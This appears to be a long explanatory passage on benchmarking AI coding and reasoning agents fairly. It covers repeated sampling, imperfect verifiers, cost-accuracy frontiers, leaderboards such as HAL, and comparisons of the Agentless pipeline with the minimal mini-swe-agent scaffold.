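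Their comparison gave both sides the same number of programs. If a model writes 10 programs and repairs each failed one once, it produces up to 20, so the baseline is pass@20 for the same model without repair. In this setup, GPT-4's success rate on APPS was 1.05 times the baseline. With 2 first drafts and up to 10 repairs of each, the rate was 0.97 times the matching pass@22 baseline. For a similar total number of programs, it is therefore better to generate more first drafts than to repair a few repeatedly.

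The largest gain for GPT-4 on APPS was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS as a whole but up to 34% on the contest problems, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' guess that hard tasks might be different. These percentages are relative to the baseline, though, and the baseline was probably low on contest problems.

Olausson and colleagues suggest that repair and resampling have such similar success rates because the problems on which a model can fix its mistakes tend to be ones it could also solve by starting over.

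The weak step in self-repair was the model's explanation of its own bugs. When human programmers explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's explanations were plainly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans. A stronger model's explanations also helped weaker models. So self-repair may become worthwhile as models get better at finding faults, and a result for GPT-4 in 2023 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

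Measuring the budget in programs also slightly favoured self-repair, because it left out the tokens used for explanations. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison with total tokens as the budget and saw the same overall trends. The later re-test of LDB, a debugging agent, fits their findings, since LDB only matched the warming baseline even with a much better model.

### 250 attempts at each bug

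*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested repeated sampling on real software using SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which a fix touches only one file. The model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, used Moatless Tools, an open scaffold for finding and editing code. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt. With 250 independent attempts per task, at least one patch was correct for 56% of the tasks. The best published system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had solved 43% with one attempt.

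The 56% is a pass@250 score, which counts a task as solved if any of 250 patches passes the benchmark's hidden tests. The 43% system had to submit a single patch without seeing those tests. Brown and colleagues' comparison therefore inflates the repeated-sampling result. The score shows that the weaker model could often produce at least one correct patch in 250 attempts, but a developer would still need a way to identify it.

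The experiment also doesn't test whether an agent beats repeated single calls to the same model, the question Kapoor and colleagues left open. Brown and colleagues compared many runs of a weak agent with one run of a strong one, and each of the 250 samples was a full agent run of many steps.

In their cost comparison, five DeepSeek attempts per task solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But DeepSeek's score again depended on using the hidden tests to choose among its five patches, so these figures don't establish a clear win for repeated sampling.

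Brown and colleagues' results on mathematics show how much can depend on that choice. On 128 problems from the MATH dataset, the chance that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They then picked the final answer by majority vote, by a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and by a combination of the two. The largest improvement in accuracy among these three methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

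Some of the correct answers were probably luck. The tiny model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. The grader checked only the final answer, and when that answer is a small whole number, a model that guesses often enough will sometimes get it right. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to the easier GSM8K problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, but they did not check Pythia's solutions this way.

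Repeated sampling also gives wrong patches more chances to pass the tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had flaky tests, which can pass and then fail on the same patch, but removing these tasks changed the results little. The opposite error occurred in CodeContests, a set of contest problems, where the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

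These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best models of 2026 solve nearly every task in SWE-bench's successor, so repeated sampling can improve scores there very little. Choosing among the samples is still difficult wherever models often fail.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Repeated sampling helps only as far as someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. Take a model that is right 30% of the time, and a verifier that accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, 30 are right and pass, and 7 of the 70 wrong ones pass too. The share of accepted answers that are right is

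0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.30 / 0.37

or about 81%. The system submits the first answer that the verifier accepts, so this is the chance that the submitted answer is right, whether it was the first sample or the five-hundredth.

More samples only make it more likely that the verifier accepts some answer. The system submits a right answer 30% of the time with one sample, 73% with up to five and 80% with up to ten, and this rate can never exceed 81%. It therefore can't match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first try, however many samples it draws. With a perfect verifier, ten samples would give 97%.

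On harder questions the limit is much lower. If the model is right 5% of the time and the verifier is the same, 34% of accepted answers are right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using the much larger test sets from the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded each number down to a whole number, but it passed the original tests because they contained no fractions.

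Weaker models wrote such false positives more often. For many of them, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so even unlimited sampling could not raise them to GPT-4o's level. Poor tests caused many of these false positives. For 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, more than a tenth of accepted programs were wrong.

The accepted answers also get worse as sampling goes on, because sampling tends to end sooner on easy tasks. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. A sample is right 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one, and the verifier accepts a quarter of wrong programs. By the calculation above, an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. After a few rejections the task is probably hard, so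 the next accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right.

Further sampling is still worthwhile if wrong answers do no harm, but if they do, it should stop at some point. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models shown, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of samples was zero. The Code Llama and Command families got worse much more slowly than Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why.

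All three had also worked on the HumanEval re-evaluation, and they write that their findings weaken its case for resampling as a way to raise accuracy. Its case for resampling as a baseline still holds, because warming's 93.2% already counts programs that passed the example tests but failed the separate grading tests as wrong. Such programs clearly lower the score of escalation, which ends with GPT-4 but still scores below a single GPT-4 call because it sometimes accepts a cheap model's faulty program before reaching GPT-4.

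### Which tests each side may use

A comparison is fair only if the baseline can use the same checks as the agent. An agent that runs example tests has information that a single call lacks, even if the prompt includes those tests, because the single call cannot run its program and try again. The retry and warming baselines remove that advantage. Kapoor and colleagues let these baselines use only the tests in the problem description, not the tests used for grading.

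Olausson and colleagues gave both self-repair and resampling the full set of tests. This makes the comparison fair, but the absolute success rates are higher than either method would reach without those tests. Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite was unfair because only the sampler benefited from the hidden tests. Researchers can still report pass@k there as an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, if they also report the score when the sampler must choose one patch.

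Someone who asks a coding assistant to complete a function usually has no tests for it, and Stroebl and colleagues note that tests written by people are rarely available when a system is in use. In SWE-bench, a developer who wants a bug fixed would have the project's existing tests, and a sampler could use them to discard patches that break something. The tests that check the repair itself came with the human fix, so neither an agent nor a baseline should have them. Mathematical answers are easier to check when the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, because the proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

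When there are no ready-made tests, a model can write its own, but these may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. If the verifier in the earlier example accepted only half of the right answers and still accepted 10% of the wrong ones, the limit would fall from 81% to 68%. An agent that writes better tests than a simple sampler could therefore have a real advantage. Researchers should let both write tests, because they can measure that advantage only if the sampler has the same model and budget for doing so. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people and left model-written ones to later work.

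## Counting the cost of a score

To compare systems at equal budgets, researchers have to choose a unit for the budget, such as model calls, tokens or dollars. Two systems that each make five model calls can differ tenfold in the tokens they use, and two that use the same number of tokens can differ tenfold in price. Often the budgets don't match in any unit, because one system costs more and solves more tasks. Researchers then plot cost against accuracy and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of systems for which no other system is both cheaper and more accurate.

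### Four systems on one chart

The HumanEval re-test by Kapoor and colleagues is a small example. The escalation strategy tries cheap models before GPT-4, the warming strategy retries GPT-4 at rising temperatures, and LDB debugs generated programs step by step. Each cost is for one pass over the 164 problems.

| System | Cost (US dollars) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 0.27 | 85.0 |
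| LDB, GPT-3.5 writes and debugs | 0.63 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, single call | 1.93 | 89.6 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 2.45 | 93.2 |

Finding the frontier means going through the systems from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that solves more problems than every cheaper one. Escalation stays, but LDB drops out because it costs more than twice as much as escalation and solves fewer problems. The single GPT-4 call and warming also meet the test, so both stay for now.

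Kapoor and colleagues apply a stricter test, which removes the GPT-4 call. A user can combine two systems by tossing a weighted coin before each problem. If warming gets a share q of the problems and escalation gets the rest, the expected results are

cost = 0.27 + 2.18q

accuracy = 85.0 + 8.2q

As q goes from 0 to 1, these points trace a straight line between the two systems on the chart. At q = 0.76, the mixture costs $1.93, the same as the GPT-4 call, and solves 91.2% of the problems, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%. At q = 0.56, it matches GPT-4's accuracy for $1.49. A system below such a line is worse than some mixture of the two systems at its ends, so Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier convex, meaning that it has no inward dents.

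The coin toss sets a minimum standard, though hardly anyone would use one in practice. Software that could even roughly identify the hard problems, and sent those to warming, would do better than the line.

The choice between systems on the frontier depends on what a solved problem is worth to the user. Moving from escalation to warming costs $2.18 more and solves about 13 more problems, or 16 cents for each extra one, while escalation averages about 0.2 cents per solved problem. Noise can also put a system on the frontier. LDB with GPT-4 in both roles would extend this frontier to $6.36 because of an insignificant 0.1-point lead.

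*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* plots accuracy against cost for nine benchmarks and adds a point at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a user can always decline to run an agent. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 38%, so the curve should start there instead and exclude any paid system that scores less.

### Dollars, tokens, calls and hours

A cost in dollars shows what a buyer pays, but prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a chart from its launch would show it at five times its later cost. Prices also depend on details that charts rarely record, such as the discount many providers give for text that the model has recently processed and stored in a cache. This discount matters for agents because they send much of the same text again at every step. The first *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* results overstated the cost of SWE-Agent,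 a coding scaffold that uses caching, because they used full prices.

Token counts don't change when a provider cuts its prices, but input and output tokens cost different amounts:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Token totals alone don't show how much more one agent costs than another, because input and output tokens are priced differently. Suppose one agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 5,000, while another reads 50,000 and writes 20,000. The second uses about a third as many tokens. At GPT-5's September 2025 prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the first costs 30 cents and the second 26 cents, so the second is only an eighth cheaper. At Claude Opus 4.1's prices of $15 and $75, they cost $3.38 and $2.25, so the second is a third cheaper.

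The choice between tokens and dollars can change which models look efficient. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran Opus 4.1 on eight benchmarks. The model was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of them, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one.

A count of visible output can also miss most of the tokens a reasoning model generates, because the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and providers may hide that text. Effort labels are little help in estimating the total. The software the leaderboard's team used translated "high" effort into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI has not published what its settings mean.

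Counting calls is an easy but unreliable way to measure cost, because a call can contain anything from a short question to an entire book. When the prompt-tuning framework DSPy added worked examples to the prompts for HotPotQA, each question cost about four times as much with GPT-3.5, even though the program made the same sequence of calls.

Dollar and token counts don't measure elapsed time, which matters to anyone waiting for an answer. In Kapoor and colleagues' check with older models, the search agent LATS cost only $8.97 with GPT-3.5, but that figure left out one problem that was still running after five hours. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran its tasks on hundreds of machines in parallel, so busy servers and providers' rate limits distorted its timings. Running the tasks one after another would have made the timings fairer, but it would have taken weeks instead of hours.

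For researchers testing whether a new method works, tokens or computation are a better measure of cost than dollars. Dollar prices change over time and can favour a company whose size lets it sell cheaply. Buyers need to know the cost in dollars at current prices.

Substitutes for price can mislead buyers. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it published a chart that used active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider, Anyscale, charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts beside the dollar figure so that readers can later recalculate the cost at current prices.

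### Asking about a novel one question at a time

Even an accurate cost figure can mislead a buyer if the benchmark uses a system differently than the buyer would. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about novels of 50,000 to more than a million words, with between 5 and 100 questions on each. The model receives each novel once, followed by all the questions about it together.

Kapoor and colleagues compared this with retrieval, in which a search step finds ten passages of 1,000 characters for each question and GPT-4 reads only those. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67.8% for the whole novel and 67.9% for retrieval. Over the full benchmark of 88 novels and about 2,300 questions, reading whole novels cost $99.80 and retrieval cost $52.80, so retrieval looked about half as expensive.

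Readers usually ask one question about a novel at a time. Without retrieval, the model then has to process the entire book for one answer, which cost $1.12 on average. Retrieval cost 5 cents, including preparing the book for search, making it about 22 times cheaper. The benchmark's format made the cost of retrieval relative to reading the whole book look more than ten times higher than it would be for these readers.

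NovelQA's format is reasonable for testing how well models handle long texts. Asking the questions separately would have raised the whole-novel cost to about $2,590 for much the same information. The comparison used prices from May 2024 and a single run. Cache discounts would now narrow the cost gap for later questions about the same book, but not for the first.

### Paying once to run more cheaply

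In Kapoor and colleagues' HotPotQA experiment, tuning for both accuracy and cost cut running costs by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B. Per-question figures leave out the cost of the tuning itself.

DSPy's simpler "few-shot" method collects worked examples on which the system succeeded, and its "random search" method builds many such sets and keeps the best. Neither considers how long the examples are. Kapoor and colleagues gathered a pool of useful examples from 50 training questions. They then used a search program to try 16 combinations of examples, temperatures and formatting instructions on 50 more questions, looking for high accuracy and short prompts. They chose the most accurate combination on the frontier. The table shows the results on 200 new questions, where a question counts as correct if the system retrieved every document needed to answer it.

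| Model and prompt | Accuracy (%) | Running cost per 100 questions ($) | One-off tuning cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 43.6 | 0.095 | none |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 47.0 | 0.384 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, random search | 49.5 | 0.376 | 2.70 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned for both | 50.9 | 0.174 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3-70B, untuned | 44.8 | 0.194 | none |
| Llama-3-70B, few-shot | 62.2 | 0.661 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-70B, random search | 61.7 | 0.643 | 4.82 |
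| Llama-3-70B, tuned for both | 60.1 | 0.374 | 3.84 |

Tuning for both costs more than the few-shot method at first, but it became cheaper in total after 1,275 questions with GPT-3.5 and 1,332 with Llama-3-70B. A product that answers millions of questions would recover the tuning cost almost at once, but a researcher who runs only the 200 test questions would not recover it.

"Similar accuracy" is a loose description. With 200 questions, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points, so the experiment could not have detected a true loss of two or three points.

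Part of the gain with Llama-3-70B came from DSPy's formatting instructions. Adding them alone, without examples, raised accuracy from 44.8% to 52.7% and lowered the running cost to $0.111. That is about half of the improvement from tuning for both, at less than a third of the running cost. The same instructions lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 43.6% to 37.7%, so they aren't a safe default.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

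Individual re-tests like these are slow and cover few systems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, led by researchers at Princeton University, tried to measure cost and accuracy together on a larger scale. Its harness accepts any scaffold wrapped in a simple Python function, runs each task in an isolated environment and logs every model call with its tokens and price. The team made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000.

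The most expensive model run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, the Browser-Use scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, while SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored about two points higher.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven of the nine benchmarks, but this alone is not a reason to choose it. It was one of the cheapest models, at 10 cents per million input tokens. Because the chart includes the option of paying nothing and solving nothing, the system with the most correct answers per dollar is always on the frontier, even if it solves very few tasks.

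The team also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting did not improve accuracy. The abstract's description of higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" is too strong, because the 21 include ties. Most combinations were also run only once. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about seven points, enough to make a small gain look like a loss. The result is good evidence that extra reasoning was often not worth its cost at these settings, but weak evidence that it reduced accuracy.

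On *HAL*, Princeton University's live leaderboard, a single call to o4-mini at low effort costs $1.74 and scores 9.2% on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. A tool-using agent built on o3 at medium effort gets the same score for $111.11. A buyer choosing between the two should take the first, since the second costs about 64 times as much. But the entries use different models, so this comparison doesn't show that the tools were useless. Showing that would require running o3 without the tools, or o4-mini with them.

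As of November 2026, the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The top entries all use models from 2025, so the leaderboard is now more useful for showing how cost and accuracy can diverge than for choosing which system to buy.

### Other ways to price accuracy

Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 scientific research problems. Because prices change, they calculate every agent's cost from one frozen price list, and they recalculate all the old costs when they update it. They include cache discounts but not the lower rates some providers charge for slower or batched service.

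Their results with ReAct, a plain scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, show why price per token is a poor guide to an agent's cost. Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost 3 to 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet, but the cheaper models often took more steps or got stuck in loops. A ReAct agent could cost twice as much with them and score lower.

GPT-5-mini was a better bargain. Running in ReAct, it scored 32% for 4 cents per problem, while the best agent, Asta v0, scored 53% and cost more than ten times as much. Asta v0 also took far more engineering work, which the reported costs leave out because they cover only model use.

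ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, intends its test to measure efficiency as well as the ability to solve puzzles. Its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that with unlimited computing power, a brute-force search through possible programs could solve the original puzzles. The organisation therefore limits what contest entrants may spend, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks at 20 cents per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

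ARC Prize's public leaderboard plots score against cost per task so that readers can weigh one against the other. When ARC Prize tested reasoning systems from the major laboratories on ARC-AGI-1, none was best on both measures. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash offered a better balance of accuracy and cost.

A single number would be more convenient than a chart. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose the expected cost of one correct answer:

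cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability that an attempt is correct

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and is right 20% of the time needs five attempts on average to get a correct answer, so its cost-of-pass is 50 cents. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass for that problem is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore include a human expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right, and use the lower of the two costs for each problem.

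By this measure, a model with a higher price per token can be the cheaper choice. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, the average cost per problem was $2.85 with OpenAI's o1 and the expert available, and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and the expert, although o1's price per token was much higher. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of the cheapest available option halved about every 2.6 months on a set of 500 mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on AIME.

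Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting over three or four answers brought no economic gain on any of six datasets. This nearly follows from the definition, because three answers cost three times as much as one, so voting would have to triple the success rate to break even. If a vote succeeds only when at least two of three independent answers are right, it changes a success rate of p to 3p² − 2p³, which is at most 1.125 times p.

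The formula assumes that a wrong answer costs only the price of another attempt and that recognising the right answer is free. Where checking is hard and mistakes have serious consequences, paying for a vote may still make sense. Cost-of-pass suits tasks with a cheap and reliable verifier, such as a proof checker, much better than medical advice.

### When cost seems beside the point

Someone who wants to know whether AI can do a task at all may object to counting costs. If an agent finds a dangerous software flaw or solves an open problem, the success is real whatever it cost. Prices also tend to fall, so an ability that is too expensive today may be cheap in a year or two.

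Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers must control for cost even if they care only about finding new designs, because accuracy can rise without any new idea. They point to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that generated many candidate programs and submitted ten. It solved almost none of the problems when it generated one candidate, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

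Each position is right about a different kind of claim. One confirmed success is enough to show that a system can do a task, and the cost of that success matters only to people who want to repeat it. But crediting the success to planning, debugging or teamwork requires comparing the system with a baseline given the same budget.

Cost limits can also make models look weaker than they are. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because doing so would have cost an estimated $20,000. A model may therefore be missing from a leaderboard only because testing it would have cost too much.

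## Scripted pipelines and minimal agents

In an agent, the model chooses when to look for faulty code, change it and test the change, while a scripted pipeline follows a fixed order. Comparing the two on the same model shows whether letting the model choose its steps helps. In July 2024, Kapoor and colleagues re-tested coding agents but left open whether planning and debugging would help on SWE-bench. That same month, researchers at the University of Illinois released a script that outperformed every open-source agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

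### How Agentless works

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTLESS*, asked whether fixing bugs really required complex agents. Their pipeline, also called Agentless, starts from an issue (the text of a bug report) and a copy of the project's code. The later of its two main versions works as follows:

1. The script lists the project's files and folders as an indented tree. The model reads the tree and the issue, and names the files most likely to need a change.
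2. The model rules out irrelevant folders. A search by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) then looks through the rest for code that resembles the issue, and the script adds those files to the list.
3. For each file on the list, the model sees only a skeleton, the header lines of its classes and functions, and picks the ones to examine.
4. The model reads those parts in full and names the places to edit, which can be as small as a single line. It does this four times, giving four sets of places.
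5. For each set, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40 candidates.
6. The model writes up to 40 short test programs that should reproduce the bug. The script runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that fail to reproduce it and selects one of the rest.
7. The script runs the project's existing tests on each candidate and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then filters these with the reproduction test and submits the commonest patch left.

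The model never runs a command or chooses what happens next. The average cost per issue is 70 cents, of which 15 cents goes to locating the code, 29 cents to writing the patches, and 26 cents to creating and running the tests.

Each narrowing step gives the model less to read but risks dropping the code that needs changing. The chosen files held about 3,400 lines on average and, in 82% of issues, included the places the developers had edited. The skeleton step cut this to about 700 lines, which included those places in 58% of issues. Showing the model complete files at this step cost seven times as much and lowered that figure to 54%. The script can't go back, so choosing the wrong file usually makes the later steps fail, although some bugs can be fixed in more than one place.

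### Agentless against the agents of 2024

The table compares both versions with open-source systems on SWE-bench Lite. A dash means that no cost was available.

| System | Model | Solved (%) | Cost per issue ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | GPT-4 | 2.67 | 0.13 |
| OpenDevin | GPT-4o | 17.33 | – |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 18.00 | 2.51 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.33 | – |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 | 19.00 | 0.45 |
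| Agentless, first version, one patch | GPT-4o | 23.33 | 0.11 |
| Aider | GPT-4o and Claude 3 | 26.33 | – |
| Agentless, first version | GPT-4o | 27.33 | 0.34 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.67 | – |
| Agentless, later version | GPT-4o | 32.00 | 0.70 |

When both systems used GPT-4o, the first version of Agentless beat SWE-agent by 9 points, and the later version beat it by almost 14. SWE-agent with GPT-4 had led the retrieval-only system by more than 15 points, but the Agentless results remove most of the support for crediting that lead to the agent's freedom to act.

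Part of that lead comes from repeated sampling, because Agentless writes many patches and an agent usually submits the result of one run. The one-patch row removes this advantage, and Agentless still beats SWE-agent and OpenDevin on GPT-4o by 5 or 6 points, at 11 cents per issue. For these two agents, letting GPT-4o choose its own steps was worse than following a sensible fixed order.

The result doesn't extend to every agent of the time. The later version's lead over AutoCodeRover-v2 is four issues, or 1.3 points, which is well within noise because the standard error of a score near 32% on 300 tasks is about 2.7 points. Eight closed-source systems scored higher than Agentless. One of them, MentatBot, also used GPT-4o and solved 38.0%, at an undisclosed cost. Xia and colleagues found that the closed-source agents did better on issues that gave no clue to the bug's location, where searching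 freely should help most.

The reproduction tests account for most of the improvement between the two versions. When Xia and colleagues chose among the later version's candidates by majority vote alone, they solved 77 issues. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. At least one candidate was correct for 126 issues, so selection still limited the result, as it did for repeated sampling. The first version cost about $1.24 per solved issue, while the 14 extra issues solved by the later version cost about $7.70 each.

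Xia and colleagues then read all 300 issues and found that 4.3% contained the exact patch that the developers later used, and another 9.7% described every step of the solution. However, 10.0% lacked information that a solver needed, such as the precise wording of an error message that a hidden test checks, and 5.0% proposed a misleading solution. They removed the issues with an exact patch, a misleading solution or missing information, which left 249. Agentless solved 33.7% of these and still ranked ninth, so leaked fixes don't explain its result.

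OpenAI adopted Agentless to present the coding performance of GPT-4o and its o1 models.

### A loop of about 100 lines

A year later, the usual simple baseline for coding was again an agent, but a very plain one. The SWE-bench team, from Princeton and Stanford, built SWE-agent in 2024, with special commands for viewing and editing files. In 2025 the team released mini-swe-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python and some separate code for running commands and calling the model.

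The model's only tool is bash, the standard command line on Linux. It reads a file by printing it and changes one by running an editing command or writing a small program. According to SWE-bench's *mini-swe-agent* page, every command runs as a separate process, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next. The history is linear, meaning the scaffold adds each command and its output to the end of a single text, which the model reads in full before its next step. Researchers can therefore read exactly the same text in the log.

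The SWE-bench team announced in July 2025 that mini-swe-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, and the project page later gave 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-swe-agent as of September 2026, just ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum. The scaffold stayed minimal throughout, so most of the 32-point rise must come from the models, including any of these public bug fixes they memorized.

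SWE-bench's shell-only leaderboard runs every model in mini-swe-agent so that the models themselves are easier to compare. The original leaderboard made this hard by mixing simple loops with systems that retrieve text or choose among several attempts. However, SWE-bench warns that results from mini-swe-agent 1.x and 2.x may not be comparable, because the older releases extracted commands from the model's text and the newer ones use the model's built-in format for calling tools. The temperature settings also differ.

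A shared scaffold makes model comparisons fairer but leaves out the quality of each company's own product, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. It also doesn't standardize the budget. *RealSWE* (2026), which describes using mini-swe-agent for every model as common practice, allowed 100 steps and set no cost limit. *CrossSWE* (2026) allowed 300 steps and up to $10 per run.

A minimal agent has so little code that the effect of a single change is easy to isolate. In an experiment reported by SWE-bench (2025), mini-swe-agent alternated between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from step to step and solved 66.6% of SWE-bench Verified, more than it did with either model alone.

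### Why the loop overtook the script

Xia and colleagues gave several reasons why agents struggled in 2024. Models made mistakes in the format of tool calls, chose poor next steps and failed to recognise misleading output, and a run could last 30 or 40 turns. Small error rates add up over so many steps. If each step has a 3% chance of sending the run irrecoverably off course, a 30-step run stays on course with probability

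0.97^30 ≈ 40%

At 0.3% per step, the figure is 91%. Agentless avoids most of this risk by leaving the model few decisions, but it loses the chance to recover from a mistake. An agent that opens the wrong file can look for another if it detects the error.

Developers then trained models for this kind of work. SWE-bench's project page says that SWE-agent's special tools became largely unnecessary as models grew more capable. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* gives a similar account of the company's own agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4. Bloop got its best results after removing custom tools and keeping only bash and one other tool, both of which Anthropic had trained the model to use. Its 71% is at least four points higher than Sonnet 4's score in mini-swe-agent, so the simplest loop was probably not quite the best one for that model.

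Evidence also comes from outside coding. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models explore databases without being given a question. Among the Qwen2.5 models, a tenfold increase in size improved accuracy by less than 3%. Two models from the next generations, which use only 3 or 4 billion parameters for each token, explored for more rounds on two of the three databases and reached a higher ceiling on the third. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training that emphasised reasoning and acting, but the generations also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

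Today's models also carry out some of Agentless's scripted steps on their own. Dan and colleagues tracked how three recent models spent their time in different scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30% of it testing, building and checking code in every scaffold, while Inkling spent 42% to 51% reading and searching. With the scaffold, programming language and run length held constant, testing after the last edit roughly doubled a run's odds of success. Agentless's script tests every patch, but in a loop, testing happens only if the model does it.

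These results don't prove that a scripted pipeline would do worse than a minimal agent today. Agentless solved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o, while mini-swe-agent's much higher scores came from newer models. A fair test would run both on the same recent model with the same budget.

A loop can do worse than a single call. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained for use in SWE-agent, on writing individual functions. The model scored 66.6 in a single call without a scaffold, 39.6 in SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps, and 63.5 with a limit of 75. The 7B version did better in the scaffold, scoring 24.5 compared with 5.9 without it. Whether a loop is a strong baseline therefore depends on the model, the task and the step limit.

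### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds in 2026

According to *DCAS* (2026), the main difference between mini-swe-agent and two fuller scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, is that mini-swe-agent has no planning phase. The other two expect the model to write a structured plan before it changes any code, and their tools and handling of the conversation are built around the split between planning and editing.

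On SWE-Bench Pro V2, these extra features made little difference to accuracy. The 642 tasks are too easy to reveal much about the best models, but the 51 hard ones leave more room for differences. The table shows how many hard tasks each model solved in each of the three scaffolds that Dan and colleagues compared. Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
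|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| Inkling | 29 | 21 | 32 |

mini-swe-agent was never the worst of the three by more than one task. Over all 642 tasks, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded and the choice of model 2.7%. The task itself explained 32%, and most of the rest was variation between runs. These shares apply only to three strong open-weight models on a nearly saturated benchmark.

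Token use differed much more. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent but 1.3 million in Pi, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every agent. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on large software systems, found a bigger gap for Claude Opus 5. The model solved 14 tasks in both Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, but in mini-swe-agent it took 3.2 times as long, generated five times as many tokens and cost 2.8 times as much.

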